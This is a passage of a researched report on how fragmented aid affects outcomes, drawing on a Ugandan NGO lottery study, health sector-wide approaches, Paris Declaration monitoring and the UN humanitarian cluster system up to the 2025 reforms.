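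They prefer to test the number of donors multiplied by the amount of aid per person. That product also rises when the same donors give more, so the test can't settle whether fragmentation makes aid work worse. They report that adding the number and the amount as separate terms left their conclusions unchanged. Their ordinary test, which adjusts for the amount of aid, answers the reformers' question more directly, despite the possible bias.

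These weaknesses affect the evidence on both sides, so a reader who dismisses the favourable national results should doubt the older findings of harm equally. A commentary on GlobalDev, a blog about development research, called the scientific support for such harm "only partial and weak".

### A charity enters villages at random

The evidence from Uganda is much more convincing, because a very large international charity chose villages by lottery when it expanded its health programme there. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) followed 127 poor rural villages. In December 2012, it compared the 66 villages that the charity had entered in June 2010 with the other 61.

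The government had already tried to place volunteer health workers in every village, but it didn't have enough suitable people. Just before the charity arrived, 73 of the 127 villages had one government worker and the other 54 had none. These workers visited families with young children or pregnant women, gave advice and basic medicines, and referred people to clinics. The charity's workers did much the same, but could also earn money by selling goods such as soap and fortified oil. They made about $19 a month on average, while the government's workers were unpaid.

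The charity recruited about one worker in each village it entered. In villages that already had a government worker, its arrival reduced the number of government workers by 0.47 per village. Households there became 13.8 percentage points less likely to receive care from any health worker, a fall of 23%. Because a lottery decided where the charity went, its arrival very likely caused both changes.

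To see why, Deserranno and colleagues separated the villages by whom the charity had hired:

| Before the charity came | Whom it hired | Households receiving care | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No government worker | A new worker | Up 33 points | Down 84 |
| One government worker | The government's worker | Down 24 points | Up 64 |
| One government worker | Somebody else | Up 7 points (not statistically significant) | Down 39 |

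The last two rows are weaker evidence than the first, because the lottery didn't decide whom the charity hired. The charity was more likely to hire the government's worker in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for village size, wealth, access to clinics and other differences, but still treat these two rows as descriptive.

Care got worse even though the same person kept visiting the same village, and the new employer's pay system is a likely explanation. The charity's workers earned commissions on what they sold and nothing for giving health advice. They worked about thirteen hours a week, and a separate survey suggests that they spent roughly a fifth to a third of that time on free health services. That comes to three to five hours a week, compared with about ten for government volunteers in similar areas. Government workers who applied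 to the charity were also more likely than those who did not apply to say that money mattered most to them in a job. The charity's pay system may therefore have caused as much of the harm as the presence of a second organization did. A charity that paid its workers for health visits might have done better, even if it hired the government's volunteers.

In villages with no government health worker, the charity's arrival also made the local school 5 percentage points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the charity was hiring teachers part-time, though they had no data on the teachers. There was no such effect in villages with a government health worker, where the charity had a more obvious person to hire.

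The charity probably still saved lives overall. If it took the government's worker in half of the 36 villages that had one, the table implies an average of about 12 *more* infant deaths per 1,000 births across those 36 villages. The 30 villages without a government worker had 84 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Averaged over all 66 villages, that is about 31 fewer. This is a rough calculation based on the descriptive rows, and the figure of 84 may be too high. It comes from a small number of villages and is a fall of more than 70%, about twice the 34% that other research in rural Africa has found for visits before and after birth. But if the true fall was only half as large, the charity would still have reduced infant deaths on average.

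The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), puts more emphasis on the supply of skilled workers. The charity often hired the government's worker where skilled workers were scarce, but where they were relatively abundant, it hired someone else and added to what the government provided.

### What the evidence supports

The Ugandan study confirms the mechanism in Knack and Rahman's model, in which an organization hires people for its own work and others bear the loss. It doesn't test the effect of having many organizations, since most villages went from no provider to one or from one to two. But together with the Nigerian survey and Pfeiffer's account of Mozambique, it makes competition for scarce staff the best-supported way fragmentation does harm.

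The evidence about paperwork is much weaker. None of these studies directly measured the hours that officials spend on separate reports and meetings, even though reformers complain about this most. The burden may be real and still have no visible effect on child deaths or growth. Officials' wasted time is a loss in itself, but the studies don't estimate what a country would gain by saving it.

Comparisons between countries don't test the effect of mergers either. A country with ten donors differs from one with twenty in many other ways, and merging twenty donors into ten would not remove those differences. The merged donors might give less, because none of them could claim the results as its own. They might also keep all their old projects and staff, so the ministry would formally deal with fewer organizations but still receive as many visitors.

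The research doesn't justify a general target for the number of donors or charities, or the assumption that fewer is better. It does support asking whether each new organization will add people and money to the work or take them from somebody already doing it. In Uganda, the answer depended largely on whether a village already had a health worker. The charity had no systematic way to find this out before choosing its villages, because the government kept no central record of where its health workers were.

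## Joint plans and shared funding in health aid

If Uganda's government and its donors had worked from one plan, with a list of who worked where, the charity could have gone to the villages that had no health worker. Governments and donors have tried to coordinate health aid this way for about thirty years, mostly without merging organizations. In some attempts donors shared money as well as plans, and in others they only made promises.

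### How a sector-wide approach works

Donors began to use the sector-wide approach (SWAp) in the mid-1990s, and Bangladesh adopted it for health in 1998, according to *Theory and practice*, a case study of the Bangladeshi programme. More than 30 countries have signed such agreements, by the count in Monash University's *Making the most of global health aid*. The details vary, but a typical one works like this:

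1. The health ministry writes a plan for the whole sector and works out what it will cost.
2. The ministry and the donors draw up one budget for the plan, covering both domestic money and aid.
3. Each donor decides how to pay. Some give money to the treasury, some pay into a joint account, and others keep running their own projects but fit them to the plan.
4. The ministry and the donors review progress together, often once a year. In Uganda and Zambia, civil society groups and members of parliament have taken part.

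The saving depends on how many donors join. If ten donors each want four reports a year, a SWAp that all ten join could reduce the ministry's reports from forty to four. If three donors stay outside, the ministry still writes sixteen.

In practice, many donors stay outside joint plans and funds, or join but keep separate projects. In Malawi, more than 20 donors were paying for over 100 projects outside the SWAp, according to OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011). In Mozambique, only half of the main health donors used the common fund. Donors in Mozambique and Tanzania also found that joint work required many meetings, and nobody had systematically measured what this coordination cost.

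### The effect on infant deaths

For years the evidence for SWAps was weak. Supporters could point to Tanzania, where infant mortality almost halved between 1997 and 2008, but it might have fallen just as fast without a SWAp. McNee judged the performance of SWAps "at best, mixed" in *Rethinking Health Sector Wide Approaches through the lens of Aid Effectiveness*.

Health economists Woode, Mortimer and Sweeney (2021) then tried to estimate what would have happened without SWAps. In *The impact of health sector‐wide approaches on aid effectiveness and infant mortality*, they found that SWAps reduced infant mortality by 5.8% to 8.1%. Their study covered 68 low- and middle-income countries, according to a later systematic review, *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*.

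Countries with SWAps tend to be poorer and less healthy than other aid recipients, so a simple comparison would be biased against SWAps. The economists therefore identified characteristics that made a country likely to adopt one, such as its income, health, region and number of donors, and chose comparison countries that resembled the adopters in these respects. They then compared changes over time in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose infant mortality falls from 100 to 60 per 1,000 births in countries with SWAps, and by 35% in the comparison countries. A 35% fall would have left the SWAp countries at 65, so the estimated effect of SWAps is a reduction of 5 in 65, or 7.7%.

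An earlier version of the research gives more detail. Sweeney (2015), in *Has the Sector Wide Approach delivered improvements in population health?*, compared 24 countries that adopted SWAps with 19 that didn't, using this equation:

$$\log(\text{IMR}_{it}) = \delta\,\text{SWAp}_{i,t-1} + \beta X_{it} + \alpha_i + \mu_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\text{IMR}_{it}$ is infant mortality in country $i$ and year $t$. The SWAp term is 1 if the country had a SWAp the year before and 0 otherwise, and $X$ stands for factors such as income and government quality. The term $\alpha_i$ removes lasting differences between countries, $\mu_t$ removes changes that all countries share in a given year, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder.

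The estimate of $\delta$ was −0.067, or infant mortality about 6.5% lower. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% lower to very slightly higher, so this version would be only suggestive on its own. The estimated reduction grew from about 4% in the first three years to 11% after more than four, though neither figure is precise. Sweeney also found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the SWAps began, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already improving faster.

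The result changed most when Bangladesh, Malawi, Nepal or Mozambique was left out, and Sweeney wondered what these four had been doing right. Many donors in Malawi and Mozambique worked outside the SWAp, so joint arrangements may help even when some donors don't take part.

Matching can't remove the problem of the capable new health minister, who might persuade donors to join a SWAp and also improve the clinics.

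### Less paperwork, or more money for health

The Monash economists think SWAps probably saved lives by reducing the burden of dealing with many donors separately. If they are right, their study is the best available evidence that paperwork affects people's health. But they inferred this mechanism without measuring officials' time. Sweeney found that the estimated effect was about as large after controlling for the amount of health aid, so SWAps did not seem to work by attracting more aid. The effect could still have come from better use of the available time and money, or from a change in what governments themselves spent.

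Governments often cut their own health spending when aid arrives. Devpolicy's *Health SWAps work* (2021) reports that about 70 cents of each dollar of health aid effectively stayed in health under a sector-wide approach (SWAp), compared with 10 to 30 cents elsewhere. It suggests that the agreements obliged governments to keep up their own spending. SWAps may therefore have saved lives partly by protecting the health budget, an effect that has little to do with the number of donors.

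This could also explain why infant mortality fell in the poorest countries, those with incomes below a dollar a day in 1990, even though SWAps reduced their health aid by nearly 30%. Suppose a country would have received $10 million without a SWAp. If each dollar of aid adds 10 to 30 cents to health spending, spending would rise by $1 million to $3 million. With a SWAp, the country gets about $7 million, but at 70 cents per dollar, spending rises by $4.9 million. The 70-cent figure is an average and may be too high for the poorest countries, but a ministry could lose aid and still have more to spend.

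### Joint programmes in Cambodia

Cambodia took a looser approach. From 2000, donors worked with the government across the health sector but kept some freedom to manage their own projects. Between 2005 and 2012, 42% of health aid came through this joint programme.

Öhler, who found no clear effect from the number or size of donors in Cambodia's provinces, also tested the effect of the joint programme, again by comparing children of the same mother. When the programme's share of a province's health aid rose by 12 percentage points, infant deaths fell by about 16 per 1,000 births (confidence interval roughly 3 to 30).

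That is about a third of the average rate in his sample, which is too large to take literally. By the same estimate, moving all of Cambodia's health aid into the programme would have prevented 80 deaths per 1,000 births, more than the number that occurred. The result also stopped being statistically significant when Öhler looked at three years of earlier aid instead of one, or counted projects instead of money. He found no benefit from using the government's own accounting and purchasing systems, but those systems were still fairly poor and handled only 5% to 7% of health aid.

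Öhler's comparison of siblings and the Monash comparison of countries both favour joint arrangements. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is more persuasive than the size of either estimate.

### What donors promised in Paris

In 2005 more than 100 donors and developing countries endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, which set out five principles. Recipient countries would set their own development strategies (ownership). Donors would support those strategies and use the countries' own systems (alignment), and would share and simplify their procedures (harmonisation). Both sides would focus aid on results (managing for results) and answer to each other for their promises (mutual accountability).

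Unlike most such agreements, this one had numerical targets, with a deadline of 2010. The OECD ran surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2011 to check progress, and 78 countries took part in the last one. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Target for 2010 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical help that donors coordinated | 50% | 57% |
| Aid given through joint programmes | 66% | 45% |
| Donor visits made jointly | 40% | 19% |
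| Donor studies of a country done jointly | 66% | 43% |
| Aid to government that appeared in its budget | 85% | 41% |
| Separate offices for running donor projects (32 countries) | 565 | 1,158 |
| Countries where both sides reviewed their promises | 100% | 38% |

Donors and governments met only one of 13 targets, the one for coordinated technical help, which they had already passed by 2007. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, described this success as donors keeping their promise to talk to each other more.

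Recipient governments generally did better than donors. The proportion with sound national development strategies, for example, more than tripled. Some countries also improved their accounting systems, but donors didn't consistently use those systems more in response. People working in recipient countries often blamed rules set at donors' headquarters. A donor that missed its targets could expect some embarrassment when the OECD published the survey, but no loss of money or influence.

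### Where the money went

Maternal and child health should have been a good test of the Paris promises, because donors were rapidly increasing their spending on it. *Trends In The Alignment And Harmonization Of Reproductive, Maternal, Newborn, And Child* (Martinez-Alvarez, Acharya and colleagues, 2017) traced this money from 64 donors between 2008 and 2013. The share that went through recipient governments fell from 47% to 39%. Governments still received more dollars, but donors sent most of the additional money through other channels.

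Even the money that went through governments mostly paid for separate projects. Donors pooled only 13% of it between 2009 and 2013, or about 5% of all the funding. The Global Fund, Gavi and the Gates Foundation pooled none of theirs. These figures show how donors paid, not what the money achieved. They may also understate how much eventually reached governments, since Gavi sent most of its money through UNICEF.

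Tanzania had been a leading example of a sector-wide approach (SWAp), and the World Bank had praised the SWAp's effect on coordination. Yet the share of maternal and child health aid that went through the government fell from 70% in 2008 to 53% in 2013. Over the same years, project funding rose from 49% of the aid to 91%, though records of aid types for 2008 are incomplete. The number of separate transactions grew from 2,563 in 2008 to 4,258 in 2011.

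Most of those transactions came from smaller donors. The United States and the Global Fund supplied more than half the money over the six years, but in 2008 they accounted for only 172 transactions, about 7% of the total. If each transaction requires its own reports and meetings, as Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues assume, Tanzania would have saved far more work by getting its small donors to pool their money than by getting the two largest to merge.

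### Why donors returned to projects

Donors wanted visible credit, which also draws them to funds for single diseases. Sweeney described projects as "easier to track, measure impact, and sell to the voters back home", whereas a donor that supplies a tenth of a national health budget can claim only a tenth of any improvement. One headquarters official told Martinez-Alvarez that pooled funds usually couldn't give the agency the control and accountability it needed.

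Donors also worried about misuse. The Paris Declaration required them to use a country's financial systems only where these gave assurance that aid would be spent as agreed. This condition was reasonable, but it gave reluctant donors an easy excuse to avoid those systems. Distrust may explain why aid to the poorest SWAp countries fell so sharply. People in Tanzania told Martinez-Alvarez that donors had sent money through the government without doing enough to strengthen its financial management. One donor representative recalled that everybody had thought "we had found the Holy Grail", but the results disappointed donors.

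The lack of good evidence made it harder to defend SWAps against these complaints. Support had begun to fade by 2011, but the Monash economists didn't publish their main study until ten years later. The benefits were also slow to appear. Sweeney's largest estimate is for SWAps more than four years old, while the average health project in Cambodia lasted only 3.6 years. A donor that expected results within a normal project cycle would probably have given up too early.

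### Two global partnerships

Health donors launched the International Health Partnership in 2007 to put the Paris principles into practice. Its members signed agreements, called compacts, to support a country's health plan. By their own account, 11 of the 15 donors that took part in its monitoring met the Paris target for joint programmes in the ten countries covered. In Mali, however, only 14 of the 50 health donors had signed the compact. Spicer and colleagues note that many observers found the partnership's implementation disappointing. In 2016 it became UHC2030, which has the broader aim of universal health coverage.

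In the next attempt, twelve international agencies, including the WHO, the World Bank, Gavi and the Global Fund, launched the Global Action Plan for Healthy Lives and Well-being for All in September 2019. A thirteenth joined later. The agencies promised to plan together, align their financial and operating policies, and review their progress jointly.

For WHO's *SDG3-GAP* (2024), independent evaluators visited or studied seven countries and interviewed about 190 people. They found that few officials in the countries knew much about the plan, and that the agencies' own staff understood it in different ways. Working groups kept no minutes of their meetings, and progress reports overstated results. Only the WHO included the plan's aims among its own performance measures. The evaluators could not confidently credit the plan with speeding up progress on health.

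The agencies also put very little money into the plan, spending $11.9 million in total from 2018 to 2024, or roughly $2 million a year for 13 agencies. According to the plan's progress reports, small, flexible grants helped some country offices work together, but the grants were short-lived. The evaluators found some evidence that pooled funds would improve coordination. They also found that nothing outside the plan rewarded agencies for cooperating. The agencies worked closely together during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the evaluators thought this was more likely due to necessity than to the plan, and much of that cooperation later faded.

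The evaluators suggested either closing the plan or replacing it with a smaller framework with clearer roles. In May 2025 the agencies chose to close it, and WHO's *Management Response* lists the closure as complete by the end of August. The agencies had promised at the start to evaluate the plan halfway through, and they deserve some credit for acting on the findings.

### Gavi's single budget

Gavi has taken the more modest step of simplifying its own dealings with each country. Countries used to apply through eight grant windows, each with a different timetable, according to Gavi (2025). For 2026 to 2030, they apply once and receive a vaccine budget and a single cash grant. Nishtar (2026), in *A new era of country ownership*, presents this as a way to spend less time on bureaucracy and give countries more control.

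Kenya, for example, will know its Gavi allocation for five years in advance and no longer has to apply for each vaccine separately (The Star, *Gavi to send vaccines cash directly to Kenya*, 2025). Gavi previously gave out money first-come, first-served, which favoured countries that could apply quickly. The new system also has a "use-it-or-lose-it" rule, under which countries can lose cash they don't spend (Gavi board paper, 2025).

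There are few results so far. Gavi's progress tracker for *The Gavi Leap* shows that the vaccine budgets came into use in 2026, two countries had applied through the new digital system, and Gavi expects to finish the rollout by the end of 2027. The tracker already lists a "significant reduction in administrative burden" as an achievement, but it gives no figure for the hours saved, and two applications are too few to measure the savings.

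It will also be hard to tell whether the change improves vaccination, because Gavi is cutting its spending at the same time. The Center for Global Development reports that Gavi raised just over $9 billion for 2026–2030, against a proposed budget of $11.9 billion. A Gavi spokesperson told Health Policy Watch (*Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*) that low-income countries will add new vaccines more slowly as a result. Vaccination rates could stall because of the cuts even if the simpler system helps.

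A single donor can achieve only a limited amount this way. Kenya had about 31 donors for maternal and child health between 2008 and 2013. If each of the other 30 required one application, Gavi's reform would reduce Kenya's total from 38 to 31. Larger savings would require several donors to share a process, or to merge, as Gavi and the Global Fund have discussed doing.

### Shared money, authority and the cost of going alone

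Sector-wide approaches (SWAps) involved substantial funding and put the health ministry in charge of the plan. Donors who pay into a country's health budget have to agree on what the money is for, and the ministry can hold them to a written plan. The ministry also runs most of the clinics, so it can carry out what was agreed. The Global Action Plan, by contrast, had 13 agencies, a tiny budget and nobody who could tell any of the agencies what to do.

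Sharing money doesn't guarantee coordination, though. In South Sudan, donors set up eight pooled funds for largely overlapping recovery work, so the pools became fragmented. Coordination also doesn't require every donor to use a joint account. Cambodia's donors kept some control over their projects, and the joint programme still seemed to help. The Monash research doesn't separate SWAps with a joint account from those without one, so it can't show how much the account adds. Authority may matter more than pooling, but no study has tested the two separately.

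The case for a penalty is mostly inferred from the failure of these arrangements, since donors lost little by ignoring them. As in Knack and Rahman's model of hiring, a donor that goes alone bears only its share of the harm. Suppose running its own project brings a donor credit worth 3 and causes extra work worth 5, spread evenly over the programmes of ten donors. Each donor gains 2.5 by going alone, but if all ten do it, each gets credit worth 3 and bears extra work worth 5, a net loss of 2. A penalty above 2.5 would remove the incentive to go alone, but a promise to cooperate would not. With only two donors, a penalty above 0.5 would be enough, because each bears half of the extra work it causes.

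A health ministry could impose such a penalty by refusing projects outside its plan, but few poor countries can afford to turn money away. The governments that fund the international agencies are in a stronger position and could make part of each agency's funding depend on joint work in countries, the kind of outside incentive that the Global Action Plan lacked.

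## Coordinating relief organizations in emergencies

A sector-wide approach needs a health ministry that can lead it and donors who can commit to it for years, and relief organizations often have neither. After an earthquake or during a war, hundreds of them may arrive within weeks, while the government may have collapsed or be a party to the fighting. Emergency relief is the kind of aid work most like AI safety, where many small groups also believe they must act fast and nobody has authority over all of them.

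### Crowding after Rwanda and the tsunami

During the relief effort after the Rwandan genocide, fear of losing contracts helped keep at least one charity in Goma quiet. The effort led to a large joint evaluation, and Eriksson (1996) brought its findings together in *The International Response to Conflict and Genocide*. Poor data and incomplete answers to a questionnaire made it hard to estimate how much the 200 or more charities had contributed. If evaluators struggled to work this out afterwards, the charities probably hadn't known it well enough at the time to divide up the work. In May 1996 aid officials from eight European countries met in Copenhagen to discuss coordination, standards and accountability, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda*.

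The response to the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 was even larger. In the first month, more than 300 agencies and 17 foreign and local military forces worked in Aceh, Indonesia. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's *Coordination of international humanitarian assistance in tsunami-affected countries* (2006) describes well-funded agencies competing for "client" populations. This led to some duplication, and agencies took on work outside their usual mandates. Nobody had fully worked out the cost of coordinating them.

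The tsunami response raised more than $14 billion, so for once there was no shortage of funds. Yet relief and recovery could have been better, according to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's *Synthesis Report*. Charities still competed, but with more money available, they competed for people to help in Aceh rather than for contracts, as they had in Goma.

Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues (2007), in *Cluster Approach Evaluation*, trace the reform that followed to a different immediate cause, the weak response in Darfur, Sudan, in 2004 and 2005. Jan Egeland, then the UN's emergency relief chief, commissioned a review, which found that some needs kept going unmet because no agency was clearly responsible for them. The standard example was people who had fled their homes without crossing a border, and so were not legally refugees. There were also large gaps in shelter, clean water and camp management.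 In September 2005 the main relief agencies agreed to use a new system, the cluster approach. An earthquake struck Pakistan the next month, and they had to use the system there before anyone had written instructions for it.

### How a cluster works

The system has changed over the years, but in its original form it worked roughly like this:

1. Agencies divide relief work into sectors, each with its own cluster. There were eleven, nine for types of help such as health, shelter and education, and two for services that relief agencies themselves need, namely logistics and telecommunications.
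2. Each cluster has a permanent global lead, which trains coordinators and may stockpile supplies. The World Health Organization leads on health, for example, and UNICEF on nutrition and on water and sanitation.
3. In a crisis, the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator for the country and the main agencies there decide which clusters to open and who will lead them. The local lead is often the global one.
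4. The lead holds meetings in the capital and usually in the affected regions, anywhere from daily to quarterly. Members compare plans, agree on standards and help to write joint funding appeals.
5. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, compiles a database and maps of "Who does What Where", known as the 3W.
6. The lead looks for gaps and asks members to fill them. If nobody does, the lead has a duty to step in with its own money or supplies, as the "provider of last resort".

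Suppose the map shows five charities supplying water in one district and none in the next. UNICEF can ask one of the five to move, but can't order it to. If all five refuse, UNICEF should supply the second district itself. The agencies weakened this duty in 2008. Under the new guidance, a lead agency that has tried its best can ask donors for more money instead.

### What the evaluators found

Stoddard's team interviewed more than 400 people and surveyed 334, mostly about Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Somalia and Uganda. In the survey, 68% said clusters were better at filling gaps than earlier arrangements. In northern Uganda, members of one cluster discovered that organizations were running duplicate programmes in the same region, and one organization agreed to move. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, became responsible for protecting people displaced within their own countries.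 It built a network of more than 30 local partners in south and central Somalia, where it had previously had no presence.

Three years later, *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2* (Steets, Grünewald et al., 2010) studied six countries and concluded that the benefits of clusters already "slightly outweigh" their costs and shortcomings. It found more attention to neglected issues such as sexual violence and child protection, but a limited effect on how many needs relief agencies met overall. Aid recipients in Myanmar, Uganda, the DRC and the occupied Palestinian territory noticed little change when clusters began.

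Both evaluations relied heavily on the opinions of people who worked in the system. Neither could compare a crisis that used clusters with a similar one that didn't, so "slightly outweigh" is an informed judgement.

Some duplication continued because it served the organizations involved. People in Myanmar and Uganda told the evaluators that one agency after another had asked them the same questions about their needs. Agencies use their own surveys to raise money and to establish themselves in an area, so they had little reason to rely on a shared one.

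### The cost in staff time

The direct cost of the clusters was less than 1% of humanitarian aid, not counting the time of the people who attended the meetings. Regular participants typically told Steets and colleagues that coordination took about a quarter of their working time, though nobody could measure this precisely.

If one employee in ten spends a quarter of the week on coordination, a relief operation uses 2.5% of its staff time this way. If salaries are 40% of its spending, that time costs another 1% of the budget, which is more than the official cost of coordination. These proportions are assumptions. The burden is also uneven, because a charity with four employees may have to send its director to meetings.

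Meetings were the most common complaint. The health cluster for Somalia had nine different meetings. Stoddard and colleagues found that the number of meetings usually peaked when clusters started, then levelled off as members merged or closed subgroups. In Uganda, clusters held all their meetings in the capital in one week of each month so that people could spend the rest of the month in the field.

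The meetings did have some value. Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross stay outside the system to protect their independence, but their staff regularly attended in almost all the places Stoddard's team examined, presumably because they learned something useful.

### Local charities and governments left out

Local charities took part about as much as they had before clusters existed and got no significant new funding, which Stoddard and colleagues called one of their most disappointing findings. After disasters in Indonesia, Mozambique and Pakistan, organizers failed to translate meetings and minutes into local languages.

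By 2010 little had improved. Clusters often met in English or French and shared information online, and many local charities couldn't spare anyone to travel to meetings in the capital. Some didn't know the meetings existed. One person surveyed described meetings where members voted publicly on each other's funding proposals, immediately approving those from large, well-known organizations and eliminating those from local ones.

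Relief agencies also barely consulted the authorities in the DRC, Uganda and the occupied Palestinian territory before setting up clusters, which then undermined local efforts to coordinate. Even so, 46% of those surveyed in 2010 thought that clusters made it easier to involve governments. In Myanmar, local hubs with a liaison officer for charities brought in more local groups over time. In the Palestinian territory, the water cluster built on a forum that local organizations had already set up. Avoiding exclusion was therefore possible, but it took staff and some knowledge of what already existed.

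### Haiti in 2010

The earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010 killed an estimated 230,000 people and displaced more than two million. It struck the capital, so the government and the UN mission were also victims. By May, more than 1,000 international organizations had provided help, according to *Inter-agency real-time evaluation in Haiti* (Grünewald and Binder, 2010). Many were small charities with little experience, and nobody could control how many came.

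Haiti already had clusters, and agencies quickly restarted them. But Grünewald and Binder called the first three months a "missed opportunity" to turn this head start and plentiful money and staff into timely results. They blamed weak leadership, slow information gathering and too little work with Haitian institutions, as well as the scale of the disaster.

The shelter cluster had particular trouble with leadership. The International Organization for Migration first led both shelter and camp management, which was too much for it. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) took over shelter in February and handed it to the UN's housing agency in November. Appointing a lead organization is of limited use if the lead keeps changing, and Davidson (2011), in *A Review of the IFRC-led Shelter Cluster Haiti 2010*, says the cluster lost momentum because of the first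 change.

More than 80 agencies worked with the shelter cluster. If each spoke for two minutes at a meeting, that alone would take more than two hours and forty minutes. To handle this, some clusters formed small advisory groups on strategy and technical questions, an approach Grünewald and Binder recommended for future disasters. Such groups save time but could make it easier to leave out local organizations.

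The IFRC ran the shelter cluster from an office in the UN peacekeeping base, which may have discouraged some Haitian groups from visiting. The peacekeepers' presence was also a problem for organizations that needed to appear neutral. Steets and colleagues, who visited Haiti a few months before the earthquake, reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross had left the protection cluster because of the cluster's link to the peacekeeping mission. Most Haitians speak Creole, and Grünewald and Binder urged agencies to send people who spoke the right languages.

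Coordination on water was one of the successes. Before the earthquake, the water cluster had scheduled its meetings at the same time as relevant national ones. Afterwards Haitians led the work, which Grünewald and Binder singled out as an example of strong leadership.

Haiti also shows why some work needs active coordination and not just a list of projects. In Léogâne, west of the capital, crews had to clear rubble before anyone could build temporary shelters. Different clusters handled the two jobs, so their leads met to agree on what to do, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Coordinating the earthquake response*. A list might have shown both jobs fully staffed while the builders waited for the rubble to be cleared.

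### Pooled funds and common forms

Some pooled funds cover a single country's crisis. Decisions are made in that country, so the fund can follow the clusters' priorities. Of the countries in the 2010 evaluation, the DRC had the largest such fund.

At first, the DRC's clusters helped choose which projects got money from the fund. This gave them the means to carry out their plans, but it also "poisoned the atmosphere", as members traded support for one another's projects and some weaker projects got money as a result. The fund later limited clusters to setting priorities and criteria, and left the awards to others.

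Stoddard and colleagues found that clusters set priorities best when they had shared money to allocate. Some people they interviewed feared that cooperation would collapse without it. They may be right, which is a reason to keep the money available, because agencies had always been free to cooperate without payment and often didn't.

Pooling funds can also add an intermediary between donors and charities. Only UN agencies could receive grants from the UN's global emergency fund, so charities had to wait for those agencies to pass the money on, sometimes for six months or more. If each intermediary keeps 7% for its own costs, a dollar that passes through two of them shrinks to about 86 cents.

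When cluster members described their projects on a common form for a joint appeal or fund, other members could comment on them before the work began. Steets and colleagues found that this improved projects and reduced duplication. But some clusters spent much of their time answering requests for information from OCHA and funders. In Uganda, OCHA and UNHCR recorded similar information in incompatible systems and lost some of it.

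There is reasonable evidence that pooled funds and common forms helped agencies choose priorities and avoid overlap. The evidence that they saved time is much weaker, because the evaluators couldn't measure precisely how much time coordination took. Reporting was still a burden in 2025, when reformers again asked donors to simplify their requirements.

### Merging the clusters

In March 2025 Tom Fletcher, the UN's emergency relief chief, began reforms called the Humanitarian Reset. Sudden American aid cuts were the main trigger, though agencies were already discussing how to reduce bureaucracy, according to ICVA, a network of charities. By then the clusters included more than 19,000 organizations, according to OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025).

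Chaiban and Waaijman (2025), in *The humanitarian Reset*, called the system "too heavy, bureaucratic, burdensome" and too centred on the UN. Chaiban worked for UNICEF and Waaijman for Save the Children, both of which lead clusters. They proposed to reduce the eleven clusters and four specialist protection groups to eight clusters:

- Shelter, camp management, and housing and land rights would become one cluster.
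- Logistics and telecommunications would become another.
- The protection cluster would absorb the groups for child protection, sexual violence and landmines.
- Early recovery would stop being a cluster, and its work would move closer to long-term development.

They chose to merge sectors that shared members, expertise, government ministries or ways of delivering aid. They rejected merging health and nutrition because the two often involve different specialists and ministries. They kept water separate from shelter because many people who need clean water still have their homes.

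The 2010 evaluation gives some support to this selective approach. Combined clusters for food and farming worked very well in Uganda and the DRC, while separate ones caused serious problems in Haiti and Myanmar. But the benefits depend on which meetings a charity attends. If three one-hour meetings become a single two-hour meeting, a charity that went to all three saves an hour, and one that went only to the shelter meeting loses an hour. Chaiban and Waaijman also warned that mergers could lose expertise. They made their recommendations without estimating how much money the mergers would save, and left that for a later plan.

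They also wanted country leaders to decide which clusters their country needed, and local organizations to share leadership from the start. A related proposal, *Humanitarian Reset Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* (2025), would allow clusters into a country only when the Humanitarian Coordinator requests them, and their role would be to support local structures, not replace them. These changes address the older complaint about exclusion more directly than the mergers do.

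Agency heads have since approved the larger protection cluster, and a new cluster now covers shelter, land and camps, according to the Global Protection Cluster. The telecommunications cluster (ETC) reported that its coordinators and those of the logistics cluster met in December 2025 to plan merging the two clusters, with rollout to follow in 2026. The UN is also reducing the number of operations with a Humanitarian Coordinator from 28 to 20, according to the Health Cluster's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package*.

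Fletcher said in December 2025 that the reset was "eliminating duplication", according to Arab News' *US pledges $2 bn for UN aid*. But the development magazine D+C reported that most of the reform groups had yet to produce concrete results. The funding cuts will make the reform hard to judge. If relief workers spend less time in meetings, the cause may be the new structure or a smaller staff.

### Which parts of the system worked

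The duty to fill gaps had the least effect. In 2007 Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which a lead had acted as provider of last resort. By 2010, 26% of those surveyed said they had seen one do so. Most leads had no spare money for it and appealed to donors instead, but agencies with emergency budgets or supplies, such as UNICEF, could fill at least some gaps.

Naming a lead agency was more useful. Almost everyone interviewed in 2010 thought coordination had improved, and new arrivals knew whom to contact. But leads with few staff in the field coordinated poorly, and in most countries nobody could make a weak lead improve. The DRC was an exception because OCHA's office there unofficially assessed every cluster twice a year, and the Humanitarian Coordinator used the results to press the lead agencies to do their job.

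Pooled money gave clusters a reason to agree on priorities, as long as the members didn't award it to themselves. Meetings worked best when members had something specific to decide, such as a standard relief package or a common daily wage for clearing debris. Many clusters instead used meetings to exchange news, which they could have done with less effort in a shared document.

Detailed shared records have the clearest results. Shelter databases in Haiti and the Palestinian territory showed where organizations were duplicating work and which people had claimed the same help more than once. In the DRC, the food cluster listed planned projects early enough for members to change them. The general 3W maps were less useful because they usually lacked local detail and didn't show whether a project had started. More complicated systems could also fail. One in Gaza was expensive to build and almost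 impossible to keep up to date.

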